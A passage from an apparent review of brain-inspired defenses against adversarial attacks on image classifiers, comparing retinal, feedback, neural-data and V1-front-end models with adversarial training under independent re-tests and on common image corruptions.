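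R-Blur's developers also tested it with randomized smoothing, which doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. The method classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an image. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a statistical test guarantees, with at least 99.9% confidence, that no perturbation within a certain L2 radius can change the winner. On 200 images from each dataset, the share classified correctly with a guarantee at radii of about 0.5 and 1.0 was close to R-Blur's accuracy under attack. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies, while the attack targeted a network with one fixed noise sample. Still, their agreement makes it unlikely that the gains against small L2 perturbations appeared only because the attack was weak.

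It is less clear how much of R-Blur's robustness comes from copying the retina. On a ten-class version of Ecoset, all components together raised accuracy against perturbations of size 0.008 from near zero to about 45%. Adding noise during training contributed most, and many defenses not inspired by biology also do this. Adaptive blur contributed the next most, and using several fixation points also helped substantially. Removing the colour fade reduced robustness only slightly. A uniform blur of similar strength barely improved robustness and reduced clean accuracy, which agrees with Reddy and colleagues' finding that unevenness matters.

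The smoothing test also supports a role for the blur. A network trained with Gaussian noise alone did slightly better than R-Blur when the test noise was as strong as the training noise. When the test noise was twice as strong, R-Blur led by more than 10 points on ImageNet at a radius of about 1.0. Even when trained without noise, an R-Blur network reached more than half the guaranteed accuracy of one trained with noise.

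### Feedback

Huang and colleagues built CNN-F to reach what they call self-consistency among the image features h, the class scores y, and a set of hidden switches z. The switches record details that the class alone leaves open, such as where in the image a feature appeared. The three are self-consistent if each is the most probable value given the other two under the network's internal model of images.

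The network reaches such a state by repetition. An ordinary forward pass produces a first guess at y and z. A backward pass runs the same filters in reverse to generate the features g that this guess implies. The network then moves its current features part of the way towards the generated ones and classifies again:

> h ← h + η · (g − h)

The step size η controls how far the features move. Forward passes after the first also use a modified rectifier. An ordinary rectifier keeps positive responses and sets negative ones to zero. CNN-F does the same where the feedback is positive or zero, but where the feedback is negative, it reverses the sign of the response first. Huang and colleagues prove that a convolutional network with this rectifier and a matching pooling rule has the same mathematical form as Bayesian classification under the internal model. The proof assumes equally common classes,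 generated features of constant length and a normalizing factor that is the same for every class. Training uses one loss to penalize classification errors and another to penalize differences between generated and actual features.

The evidence for feedback without adversarial training comes from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of ten classes of clothing. A small CNN-F with two convolutional layers resisted 40-step PGD better than the same network without feedback, and its advantage grew with the attack budget. Training with more rounds of feedback also improved resistance. Huang and colleagues published these results only as charts.

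Huang and colleagues tried two forms of the attack, one aimed at the output of the first forward pass and one at the final output after all the rounds. The second was less effective because its gradients had to pass through many repetitions and through approximations of the modified rectifier and pooling, a problem that Athalye and colleagues had warned of in networks that feed their output back in. Huang and colleagues therefore reported scores under the stronger first-pass attack. But that attack targets an early output that later rounds revise, so accuracy probably recovers somewhat simply because the features move away from the point for which the attacker optimized. An attack with good gradients through the whole loop might do considerably more damage.

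CNN-F's developers never compared this version with adversarial training. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they used adversarial training on every network, so those results are for CNN-F combined with adversarial training.

### Training on neural recordings

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, took their training signal from the visual cortex of mice. They showed the mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. Because single responses are noisy and most photographs appeared only once, the team trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph and the mouse's running speed and pupil measurements. They used these predictions in place of the raw recordings.

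They didn't ask the classifier to reproduce individual neurons. For each pair of pictures, they computed how similar the predicted responses were across the whole population, on a scale from −1 to 1. The classifier then had to find the same pairs similar and the same pairs different:

> L = L_task + α · [ arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain) ]²

L_task is the usual classification loss, the two S terms are the similarities in the network and in the mouse data, and α sets how much the match counts. The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a mismatch counts for more when the similarity is near −1 or 1. Every training step used a batch of labelled CIFAR-10 images for the first term and pairs of the pictures shown to the mice for the second. Training also selected which of five layers to match, and in most runs it was a fairly early one.

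Li and colleagues tested an 18-layer ResNet on grey CIFAR-10 images. They searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's classification of each of 1,000 images, and reported the median size. This is roughly the fixed budget at which half the images would be misclassified. As controls for the neural similarity data, they used the same data in shuffled order and a signal from an early layer of VGG19, a standard image network.

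| Added training signal | Median L∞ size | In grey levels | Median L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 features | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse data | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Training on the mouse data gave the best result in both norms, and the search for step sizes and attack lengths was thorough for its time. But shuffling the data removes the information about which pictures look alike to a mouse, and training on the shuffled data still produced more than half of the L∞ gain and half of the L2 gain. The gain that depends on real brain structure is about a tenth of a grey level.

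Li and colleagues give 0.029, or about 7 grey levels, as the corresponding figure for adversarial training, more than eight times the size their own network withstands. They don't explain how they obtained it or whether it comes from grey images, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but no plausible difference in method would close the gap. They point out that adversarial training, unlike their method, concentrates on the norm used in training. Later tests with more attacks found gains in L∞ and L1. The text also reports a gain in L2 and none in L0, which counts how many values change, but the chart's caption reverses these two results.

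It remains unclear which property of the neural responses improves robustness when networks are trained on neural data. If researchers knew, they could build that property into networks directly, without recordings. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) tested one candidate in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*. Earlier recordings from mouse V1 had shown that when the independent directions of variation in the population's activity across images are ranked from largest to smallest, the variance along the nth direction is proportional to 1/n. Nassar and colleagues imposed this pattern on artificial networks and found that it made them more robust to adversarial attacks. Their result suggests that some of the benefit of training on neural data could come from a general statistical property of the responses, without any information about particular images.

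Other researchers doubt that V1 is the right area to copy. *Monkey upload* argues that V1 is a noisy target because it responds to simple features such as edges and bars, which makes its responses sensitive to slight changes in the image. It proposes aligning several stages of a network with the macaque visual system. In 2022, Dapello, Kar and colleagues aligned networks with the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognizing objects, in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, these networks became more robust to attack and behaved more like human subjects.

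Recordings from people are coarser, because researchers usually have to measure from outside the skull. Shao, Beck and colleagues used brain imaging to guide networks in *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024). *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional networks* also reports that neural guidance improves adversarial robustness, and examines whether the improvement comes from a change in how much the networks rely on coarse and fine image detail. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, appears to give a weaker signal. The title of *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) describes the benefit of training with human EEG as limited.

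The effect has the same direction in mice, monkeys and people, but that is little evidence of its size. The mouse experiment also shows why a shuffled control is essential. Without one, a researcher cannot tell whether a network has learned something from the brain or has only benefited from an extra constraint during training.

### The largest useful budgets

The table below covers the retinal, feedback and mouse-data models. Accuracy counts as useful if a network keeps at least roughly half of its clean accuracy. All perturbation budgets are L∞.

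| Model | Dataset | Largest budget with useful accuracy | Accuracy there | Gap to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal sampling | ImageNet10 | 2.6/255 | 60.0%, by the lenient top-three rule | No comparison run |
| Retinal sampling | CIFAR-10 | Below 13/255; charts only | Charts only | 31 points at 13/255, where retinal sampling has about 0% |
| R-Blur | Ecoset, ten classes | 2/255 | About 45% | No figure printed at this budget |
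| R-Blur | ImageNet and full Ecoset | 0.5/255 | 35–44% | 24–26 points, averaged over the Auto-PGD tests |
| CNN-F | Fashion-MNIST | Charts only | Charts only | No comparison run without adversarial training of CNN-F |
| Mouse V1 data | CIFAR-10, grey | 0.9/255 | About half of the images | Adversarial training withstands about 8.5 times the budget |

The models can't be ranked from these rows, because the attacks, datasets and rules for success all differ. R-Blur's two rows show that the dataset alone can matter a lot, since it keeps useful accuracy with ten classes at a budget four times as large as with several hundred or a thousand. This is probably because a perturbation can reach fewer wrong classes. R-Blur's tests also stop at 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget, and by then it had already lost most of its accuracy on the larger datasets. Adversarial training does clearly better under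 attack in all three sets of tests that compare against it.

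## Independent re-tests at standard budgets

Most of the scores so far come from the defenses' developers, who often tested at budgets well below the standard 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Independent researchers have since attacked several brain-inspired defenses at the standard budgets. Like the original tests, these re-tests give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so if two valid attacks on the same network give different scores, the lower one is closer to the true value.

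### Four models and their matched opponents

Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, attacked four of the models from the previous sections: retinal sampling, CNN-F, the network trained on mouse recordings, and VOneNet. They compared each with the same underlying network after ordinary training and after separate adversarial training runs at 4/255 and 8/255. They tested VOneNet on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10. The developers of retinal sampling and CNN-F had not run such matched comparisons.

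Machiraju and colleagues tested the defenses with Auto-PGD at L∞ budgets of 0.25, 1, 4 and 8 grey levels, using the methods of Athalye and colleagues to adapt the attack to the defenses. They measured robust accuracy at least 3% below the developers' figures. The gap was largest for CNN-F, which fits the earlier suspicion that its developers' attack had poor gradients. The paper doesn't list the developers' figures used for this comparison.

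At the small budgets, accuracy collapsed in the ordinarily trained networks, while the brain-inspired models did about as well as the adversarially trained ones and sometimes better. At 4/255 and 8/255, the brain-inspired models fell behind the adversarially trained ones. The paper shows these results in a bar chart, so the size of each gap is uncertain, but the direction matches the crossover that Dapello's and Piper's scores imply for V1 front ends. Here the same pattern appears in three quite different designs.

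Machiraju and colleagues conclude that brain-inspired models are a low-cost alternative to adversarial training, partly because of their accuracy on common corruptions. For adversarial attacks, this conclusion holds at most at small perturbation budgets. Even there, the adversarially trained models were at the same disadvantage as in the V1 papers, because they had been trained for much larger perturbations.

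### The V1 front end at 8/255

Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 with a small three-layer convolutional network. They replaced the network's first layer with the block and compared the result with an adversarially trained version of the original network. They also tried a front end with no connection to neuroscience, the wavelet scattering transform. It uses fixed mathematical filters to break an image into localized waves of several scales and orientations. They added random noise to the transform's output and tuned only the strength of the noise.

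All attacks had an L∞ budget of 8/255. PGD took 20 steps of 2/255.

| Network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end | 58.7% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 front end without noise | 64.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters with V1 noise | 68.3% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets, noise 0.15 | 50.8% | 26.4% | 24.0% | 41.4% |
| Wavelets, noise 0.10 | 56.3% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
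| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The V1 network and the adversarially trained network have nearly the same clean accuracy, but under PGD the V1 network's accuracy is less than a third of the other's. At 9.5%, it is about what a network would score by always naming the same one of the ten classes. Su and Kempe still count this as slight but genuine robustness, because their plain network's accuracy falls to zero.

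Neither the VOneBlock's filters nor its noise provides much robustness alone. Without the noise, robustness disappears, and applying the same noise after random filters leaves 0.1% accuracy under PGD. Replacing the V1 noise with noise of constant strength also removes nearly all PGD accuracy. The wavelet front end, by contrast, works best with constant noise.

The AutoAttack column overstates the V1 network's robustness. PGD left only 9.5% of the images correctly classified, so at most about that share can be robust. Even the one-step attack lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did. By AutoAttack alone, the V1 network is slightly ahead of adversarial training, 27.6% to 26.2%, but it trails by almost 17 points when each network is given its lowest score from any attack.

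Su and Kempe highlight 41.4% for a wavelet network, but its score under the same rule is the lowest one, 24.0%. That is about two points below adversarial training, and the network's clean accuracy is seven points lower. The version with weaker noise comes close to adversarial training on clean images but trails it by 5.5 points under attack. Wavelets don't beat adversarial training in this experiment, though they clearly beat the V1 front end, as the paper's title claims.

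The VOneBlock was also tested on smaller images than it was designed for. Dapello and colleagues designed it for 224-pixel photographs, where a 25-pixel filter spans about a ninth of the width. The same filter would span more than three quarters of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. Su and Kempe report using the block's default settings, but the size of its output implies that the filters moved one pixel at a time instead of four, and they don't say whether they rescaled the filters. A version designed for small images might do better. But image size can't be the whole explanation, because VOneNet kept only 1.2% at 4/255 in Piper's ImageNet tests.

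### Why AutoAttack overrates noisy networks

In Su and Kempe's tables, all 14 networks with noise keep more accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, and all four without noise keep less. So AutoAttack's weakness on the noisy networks comes from noise in general, not from anything particular to V1.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) identifies a likely cause in AutoAttack's code. AutoAttack counts an image as a successful adversarial example if the network misclassifies it once. One check is enough for a deterministic network, but a noisy network might classify an unaltered image correctly on only 70% of passes. If AutoAttack's check is one of the other 30%, it keeps the unaltered image as its adversarial example and stops attacking it. The network still classifies that image correctly on 70% of later passes, although a real attack might have brought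 that rate close to zero.

The remedy is to run each candidate 20 times and keep the one that the network classifies correctly least often. This lowered AutoAttack's L∞ scores by 6 to 11 points on three defenses that use an image generator to clean up the input before classification. The new scores were close to or below those from PGD with averaged gradients. The experiment didn't include V1 front ends, and Su and Kempe's 18-point gap is larger than these drops, so this flaw may explain only part of that gap.

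AutoAttack's random mode, which Su and Kempe used, runs only the two self-adjusting versions of PGD, without FAB or Square Attack, so it lacks much of the variety that makes the standard version reliable when gradients are poor. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that the random mode was less effective than the standard one against a defense that randomly transforms its input, and that both were weaker than an ordinary attack with averaged gradients.

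Noise can also hurt the defender. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) notes that an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may only have to wait for a random draw on which the defense fails. It also reports that defenses often stay robust without the noise, and recommends avoiding randomness in both use and testing.

### Networks driven into saturation

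Developers have sometimes claimed that brain-inspired defenses also work at large budgets. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) took their idea from dendrites, the branched extensions through which a neuron receives signals. A dendrite can act like a switch that is either far below or far above its threshold, so a small change in input has little effect. They imitated this by adding a training penalty that pushed the artificial neurons into the flat, saturated parts of their response curves.

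Their test used MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to a single PGD step of size ε from the original image.

| Network type | Adversarially trained | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid units | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Fully connected, rectified units | 91.0% | 94.6% |
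| Convolutional | 83.8% | 98.5% |

The saturated networks did better in all three comparisons without training on any adversarial images. The networks they were compared with had trained only on examples from the same one-step attack, a weaker method than the PGD training that Mądry and colleagues introduced later that year.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) offered a less favorable explanation in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated networks and found that more than 98% of the gradient values were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every value was zero, so the attack returned those images unchanged.

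The zeros come from rounding. A sigmoid unit has the output σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the slope σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)). At z = 20, the output is so close to 1 that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0. If the attacker halves the input to 10, the output is still 0.99995, but the slope is about 0.000045. The computer can represent that value, and the attack needs only its sign.

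Brendel and Bethge reduced the gain of the sigmoid units to compute the gradient, then gave the resulting image to the original network. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar rescaling of the last layer reduced the accuracy of a network of rectified units from 98.0% to 8.4%. They didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code and did not test a convolutional network, so they could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. But their copies reproduced the apparent robustness, so the original results need evidence that rounding in the gradient calculation did not cause them.

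The choice of attack made the mistake easy to miss. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, warns that the fast gradient sign method was never intended as a strong test and should never be the only one. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks, but these fail too when they follow the same zero gradient.

### An ensemble of resolutions and layers

The more recent case is harder to settle. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, drew on the small involuntary movements of the eye and on the loss of detail and colour away from the point of gaze. Their defense works in three stages:

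1. It makes copies of a CIFAR image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and enlarges them all to the original size. Each copy gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and slight changes in contrast and colour. The network receives all four at once.
2. A separate small classifier reads each of several layers of the network. An attack aimed at the last layer usually leaves the features in earlier layers looking like the true class.
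3. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of that classifier's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the classifiers. For every class, it then takes a middle or third-highest score, so that one overconfident classifier cannot decide the result.

Only the first stage imitates vision. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea for CrossMax from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

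The defense's reported robust accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The best adversarially trained networks on the public leaderboard at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%. If these figures are correct, the defense roughly matched the leaders on CIFAR-10 and beat them on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The 72% came from testing three of these networks combined on only 128 images. A single network scored 53% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100.

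Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the public code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. They repeated each evaluation ten times because of the noise, and improved the attack in stages:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
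| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average, found perturbations for that easier network and applied them to the real defense. CrossMax had been hiding the useful gradients, probably because the score for each class depends on whichever classifier currently has the right rank, and a small change to the image can change which classifier that is. The random changes to the input further hindered gradient attacks by filling the loss surface with spikes where they get stuck.

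A simple check could have exposed the problem. The tester retrains only the last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. An effective attack should succeed every time, but the original attack succeeded on 60% of the images.

The attack on this defense kept improving until it averaged about 100 gradients per step, more than testers of V1 front ends usually take. Su and Kempe averaged 10, so the V1 network's 9.5% may still be too high.

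Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued that their defense is robust because attacks on it produce images that begin to look like the target class, as attacks on robust networks often do. Zhang and colleagues answer that such images don't prove a network is robust. ME-Net, an earlier defense with equally interpretable perturbations, fell from a reported 40.8% accuracy under attack to 18.2% in Croce and Hein's tests.

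### A re-test that broke its own budget

The first version of the re-test by Zhang and colleagues wrongly put the ensemble's robust accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could have reached 160/255. Zhang's team acknowledged the mistake, corrected the attack and added results from independent tests by a second group. The scores in the table above come from the corrected version. The team now saves the attacked images and measures them with a separate program.

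With the budget enforced, Fort found a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with Zhang's 13.6%. These figures don't conflict, because Fort attacked a stronger network that used all 54 layers, and a better attack might lower his score too. No one has run the same test on the three-network ensemble behind the 72% claim, because neither its weights nor its training code is public. The 72% is doubtful mainly because the ensemble relies on the same CrossMax rule and the same kind of noise.

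Fort also questions whether every successful attack at 8/255 should count against a network. At a lecture, he showed an audience two attacked images and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people took the attacked house for a road and the attacked sea for a mountain, as the network had. If a perturbation changes what people see, the standard budget is too large for that image. The demonstration is weak evidence, though, because it used only two small images and limited the possible answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that only some of their successful perturbations had a recognizable meaning.

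### How adversarial training fares under the same treatment

Re-tests also lower the scores of adversarially trained networks, but usually by much less. The table compares the cases above with two adversarially trained networks that Croce and Hein attacked using AutoAttack.

| Network | Dataset | Earlier score | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated, sigmoid units (copy) | MNIST | 96.6% | 1.7% |
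| Saturated, rectified units (copy) | MNIST | 98.0% | 8.4% |
| Ensemble of resolutions and layers | CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of resolutions and layers | CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry) | CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Adversarially trained, from the library Dapello used | ImageNet | 33.4% | 27.6% |

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a network's first reported score is accurate. Croce and Hein attacked 49 deterministic networks, most of them trained with some form of adversarial training, and 13 scored more than 10 points lower than first reported. Randomized defenses did worse overall, with scores falling by 5.9 to 37.7 points in nine evaluations.

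V1 front ends are also randomized, but their small-budget scores are unlikely to collapse on that scale, because VOneNet's accuracy at 1/255 fell by only about three points when Dapello and colleagues tried stronger attack settings. At 4/255 and above, accuracy is already too low to fall much further.

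## Performance on ordinary image corruptions

Adversarial training is clearly the stronger defense at the standard attack budgets. Machiraju and colleagues base much of their case for brain-inspired models on common corruptions instead, and report that these models outperform adversarially trained ones on them. If they are right, this matters in practice, because fog and sensor noise probably affect most cameras far more often than attacks do. But the evidence varies with the model, the dataset and the attack budget used in adversarial training.

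### VOneNet and EVNet on ImageNet-C

Dapello and colleagues used ImageNet-C to compare VOneResNet50 with plain ResNet-50, the network adversarially trained at 4/255, and a ResNet-50 trained specifically to handle corruptions. The training images for this last network included some with noise from a generator that learned to confuse the classifier as much as possible, and some that were stylized, keeping an object's shape but replacing its texture with that of a painting.

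| Corruption | ResNet-50 | VOneResNet50 | Adversarially trained | Noise and stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.6% | 34.6% | 23.6% | 61.6% |
| Shot noise | 27.9% | 33.4% | 22.3% | 60.7% |
| Impulse noise | 24.5% | 31.9% | 14.8% | 59.9% |
| Defocus blur | 38.8% | 37.8% | 24.4% | 41.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.1% | 35.7% | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Motion blur | 37.9% | 37.4% | 33.2% | 46.0% |
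| Zoom blur | 34.5% | 34.0% | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| Snow | 30.1% | 25.2% | 29.5% | 47.7% |
| Frost | 36.7% | 36.8% | 31.2% | 52.2% |
| Fog | 43.6% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 54.9% |
| Brightness | 66.8% | 62.4% | 54.1% | 68.2% |
| Contrast | 38.8% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 49.3% |
| Elastic distortion | 44.8% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 52.7% |
| Pixelation | 47.0% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| JPEG compression | 55.1% | 61.0% | 58.7% | 59.3% |
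| Mean | 38.8% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 52.6% |

VOneResNet50 beats the adversarially trained network on 13 of the 15 corruption types, all except zoom blur and snow. About a third of its average lead of 7.7 points comes from fog and contrast, where the adversarially trained network does very badly. Those two types also account for about two thirds of the gap by which the adversarially trained network trails plain ResNet-50. But adversarial training improves on the plain network by 4 to 9 points on glass blur, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

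Some of the adversarially trained network's deficit reflects its lower clean accuracy. On average, it keeps 52% of that accuracy on corrupted images, about the same as the plain network (51%) and less than VOneResNet50 (56%).

VOneResNet50's advantage over the plain ResNet50 is much less secure. It gains on noise, glass blur and pixelation, but loses 13.5 points on fog and 10.3 on contrast. The front end has a milder form of adversarial training's weakness on these two types. Summed over all 15 corruption types, VOneResNet50 scores 18.6 points higher than the plain ResNet50, but 16.3 of those points come from pixelation. Without pixelation, the two means would differ by less than 0.2 points.

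EVNet extends both the gains and the losses. Piper and colleagues report a mean of 41.9% for EVResNet50, 40.4% for their version of VOneResNet50 and 32.5% for the adversarially trained network. They give scores for single corruptions only in a chart, but they print a mean for each category:

| Category | ResNet-50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
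| Weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |

These category scores match the overall means only if brightness counts as a digital corruption, which leaves snow, frost and fog under weather. With the same grouping, Dapello's scores for the adversarially trained network average 20.2% on noise, 31.7% on blur, 23.0% on weather and 45.5% on digital corruptions. EVResNet50 beats that network in every category, but it has the worst weather score of the three networks in the table, even though its subcortical stage adjusts for overall brightness and local contrast.

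The V1 stage doesn't seem necessary for EVNet's corruption score. When Piper and colleagues removed the VOneBlock and kept the subcortical stage, the mean score rose from 41.9% to 42.7%, the best of all their variants. Removing the colour-sensitive parvocellular pathway lowered the score to 34.9%, below plain ResNet-50, but clean accuracy also fell by about 10 points. Removing contrast normalization changed almost nothing. Light adaptation contributed about 1.5 points.

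### The feedback, retinal and mouse-data models

Machiraju and colleagues ran their matched comparison on corrupted images as well as attacks, using ImageNet-C for VOneNet and CIFAR-10-C for the other three models. The table shows their results for adversarial training at 4/255. The last two columns give the brain-inspired model's lead in points, first over all 15 corruption types and then over the 13 types excluding fog and contrast.

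| Model | Plain | Brain-inspired | Adversarially trained | Lead, all types | Lead without fog and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (CNN-F) | 67.5% | 77.2% | 76.9% | +0.3 | −5.0 |
| Retinal sampling | 66.9% | 75.5% | 75.4% | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Mouse V1 data | 72.3% | 70.6% | 80.0% | −9.3 | −12.2 |
| VOneNet (ImageNet-C) | 38.1% | 38.2% | 31.1% | +7.1 | +5.0 |

Machiraju and colleagues report a mean of 77.9% for the feedback model, which would put it one point ahead, but the 15 scores they list average 77.2%, so either the mean or one of the scores is a misprint. They don't report how much scores vary between training runs, and leads of 0.3 and 0.1 points are too small to count as wins. The network trained on mouse data scores below both adversarial training and its own plain baseline. VOneNet on ImageNet is therefore the only clear case of a brain-inspired model beating adversarial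 training at 4/255.

Three of the four brain-inspired models outperform adversarial training at 8/255. The feedback model leads by about 4 points, retinal sampling by 7 and VOneNet by 15, while the mouse-data network still trails by 4. These leads are due more to the harm done by training with large perturbations than to the models' biological features, because the same base networks do better in every case when trained at 4/255 instead.

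All four brain-inspired models beat adversarial training on fog and contrast, and Machiraju and colleagues describe them as excellent on both, but only the feedback model is much better than an ordinary network. On fog it scores 89.5%, compared with 80.1% for its plain baseline and 62.3% for adversarial training at 4/255. On contrast the scores are 90.1%, 59.9% and 47.4%. Retinal sampling stays within two points of its plain baseline on both. The mouse-data network scores 17 points below its baseline on fog and 13 below on contrast, and VOneNet scores 13 and 8 points below.

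On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training handles Gaussian noise better than the brain-inspired defenses do. Adversarial training at 4/255 scores between 79% and 84%, compared with 66% for the mouse-data network, 57% for the feedback model and 47% for retinal sampling. On ImageNet-C, however, the same kind of training lowers accuracy under Gaussian noise from 31% to 28%. The gain on 32-pixel images therefore does not carry over to photographs, at least at this training budget.

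R-Blur, the defense that blurs the periphery of an image, provides a second positive result on large images. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj tested it on 17 of the 19 available corruption types (the usual 15 plus four extras). They used two images per class from ImageNet and five per class from Ecoset.

| Network | ImageNet, corrupted | Ecoset, corrupted |
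|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 33.6% | 39.4% |
| Retinal sampling | 32.5% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial training at about 2/255 | 34.2% | 38.5% |
| VOneBlock | 35.8% | 40.7% |
| R-Blur | 39.0% | 45.6% |

R-Blur beats adversarial training by 4.8 points on ImageNet and 7.1 on Ecoset, and the VOneBlock beats it by about 2 points on each. Retinal sampling does not consistently beat either adversarial training or the plain network. Shah and Raj left out Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur because R-Blur applies both to its input, but they kept other kinds of noise and blur. Since R-Blur trains with noise, some of its lead may come from training on similar corruptions.

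### A smaller training budget

In Shah and Raj's test, adversarial training at about 2/255 did little harm to accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, showed that it can improve that accuracy considerably. They systematically compared perturbation budgets by training 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at 8/255, and 82.7% at 1/255. Training at 1/255 lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.8 points. A wider network's accuracy on corrupted images improved by a similar amount, from 75.6% to 84.8%.

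L2 training did slightly better still. The best average came at a budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual L2 test budget for CIFAR-10:

| L2 training budget | Mean, 15 types | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 74.6% | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
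| 1 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

An L2 perturbation of 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by less than half a grey level. Most of the corruptions are much larger, with an L2 size between 1 and 13, yet training on tiny worst-case changes helps against them. The best perturbation budget for training varies by corruption type, with accuracy peaking at a budget of about 0.05 for frost and at 0.5 for impulse noise.

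Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast even at the smallest perturbation budget. A variant called AdvProp largely avoids the loss on fog. It trains on clean and adversarial images together but has separate normalization layers for each, and it uses only the clean-image layers at test time. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, AdvProp scored 88.2% on fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and 82.9% overall, but its accuracy on contrast still fell to 68.6%.

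These results suggest that Machiraju's comparison on CIFAR-10-C was too favorable to the brain-inspired models. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget gained 8 to 9 points over a plain network, about as much as the feedback and retinal models gain over their own baselines, and it started from a stronger baseline. Neither group directly compared the brain-inspired models with adversarial training at 1/255.

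On larger images the benefit is much smaller. Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, because tuning the perturbation budget on the full dataset would have taken too much compute. Mean accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with L∞ training and to 48.4% with L2 training. The L2 gain came from severe corruptions, with accuracy rising from 25.4% to 27.9% at the highest severity and falling slightly at the lowest.

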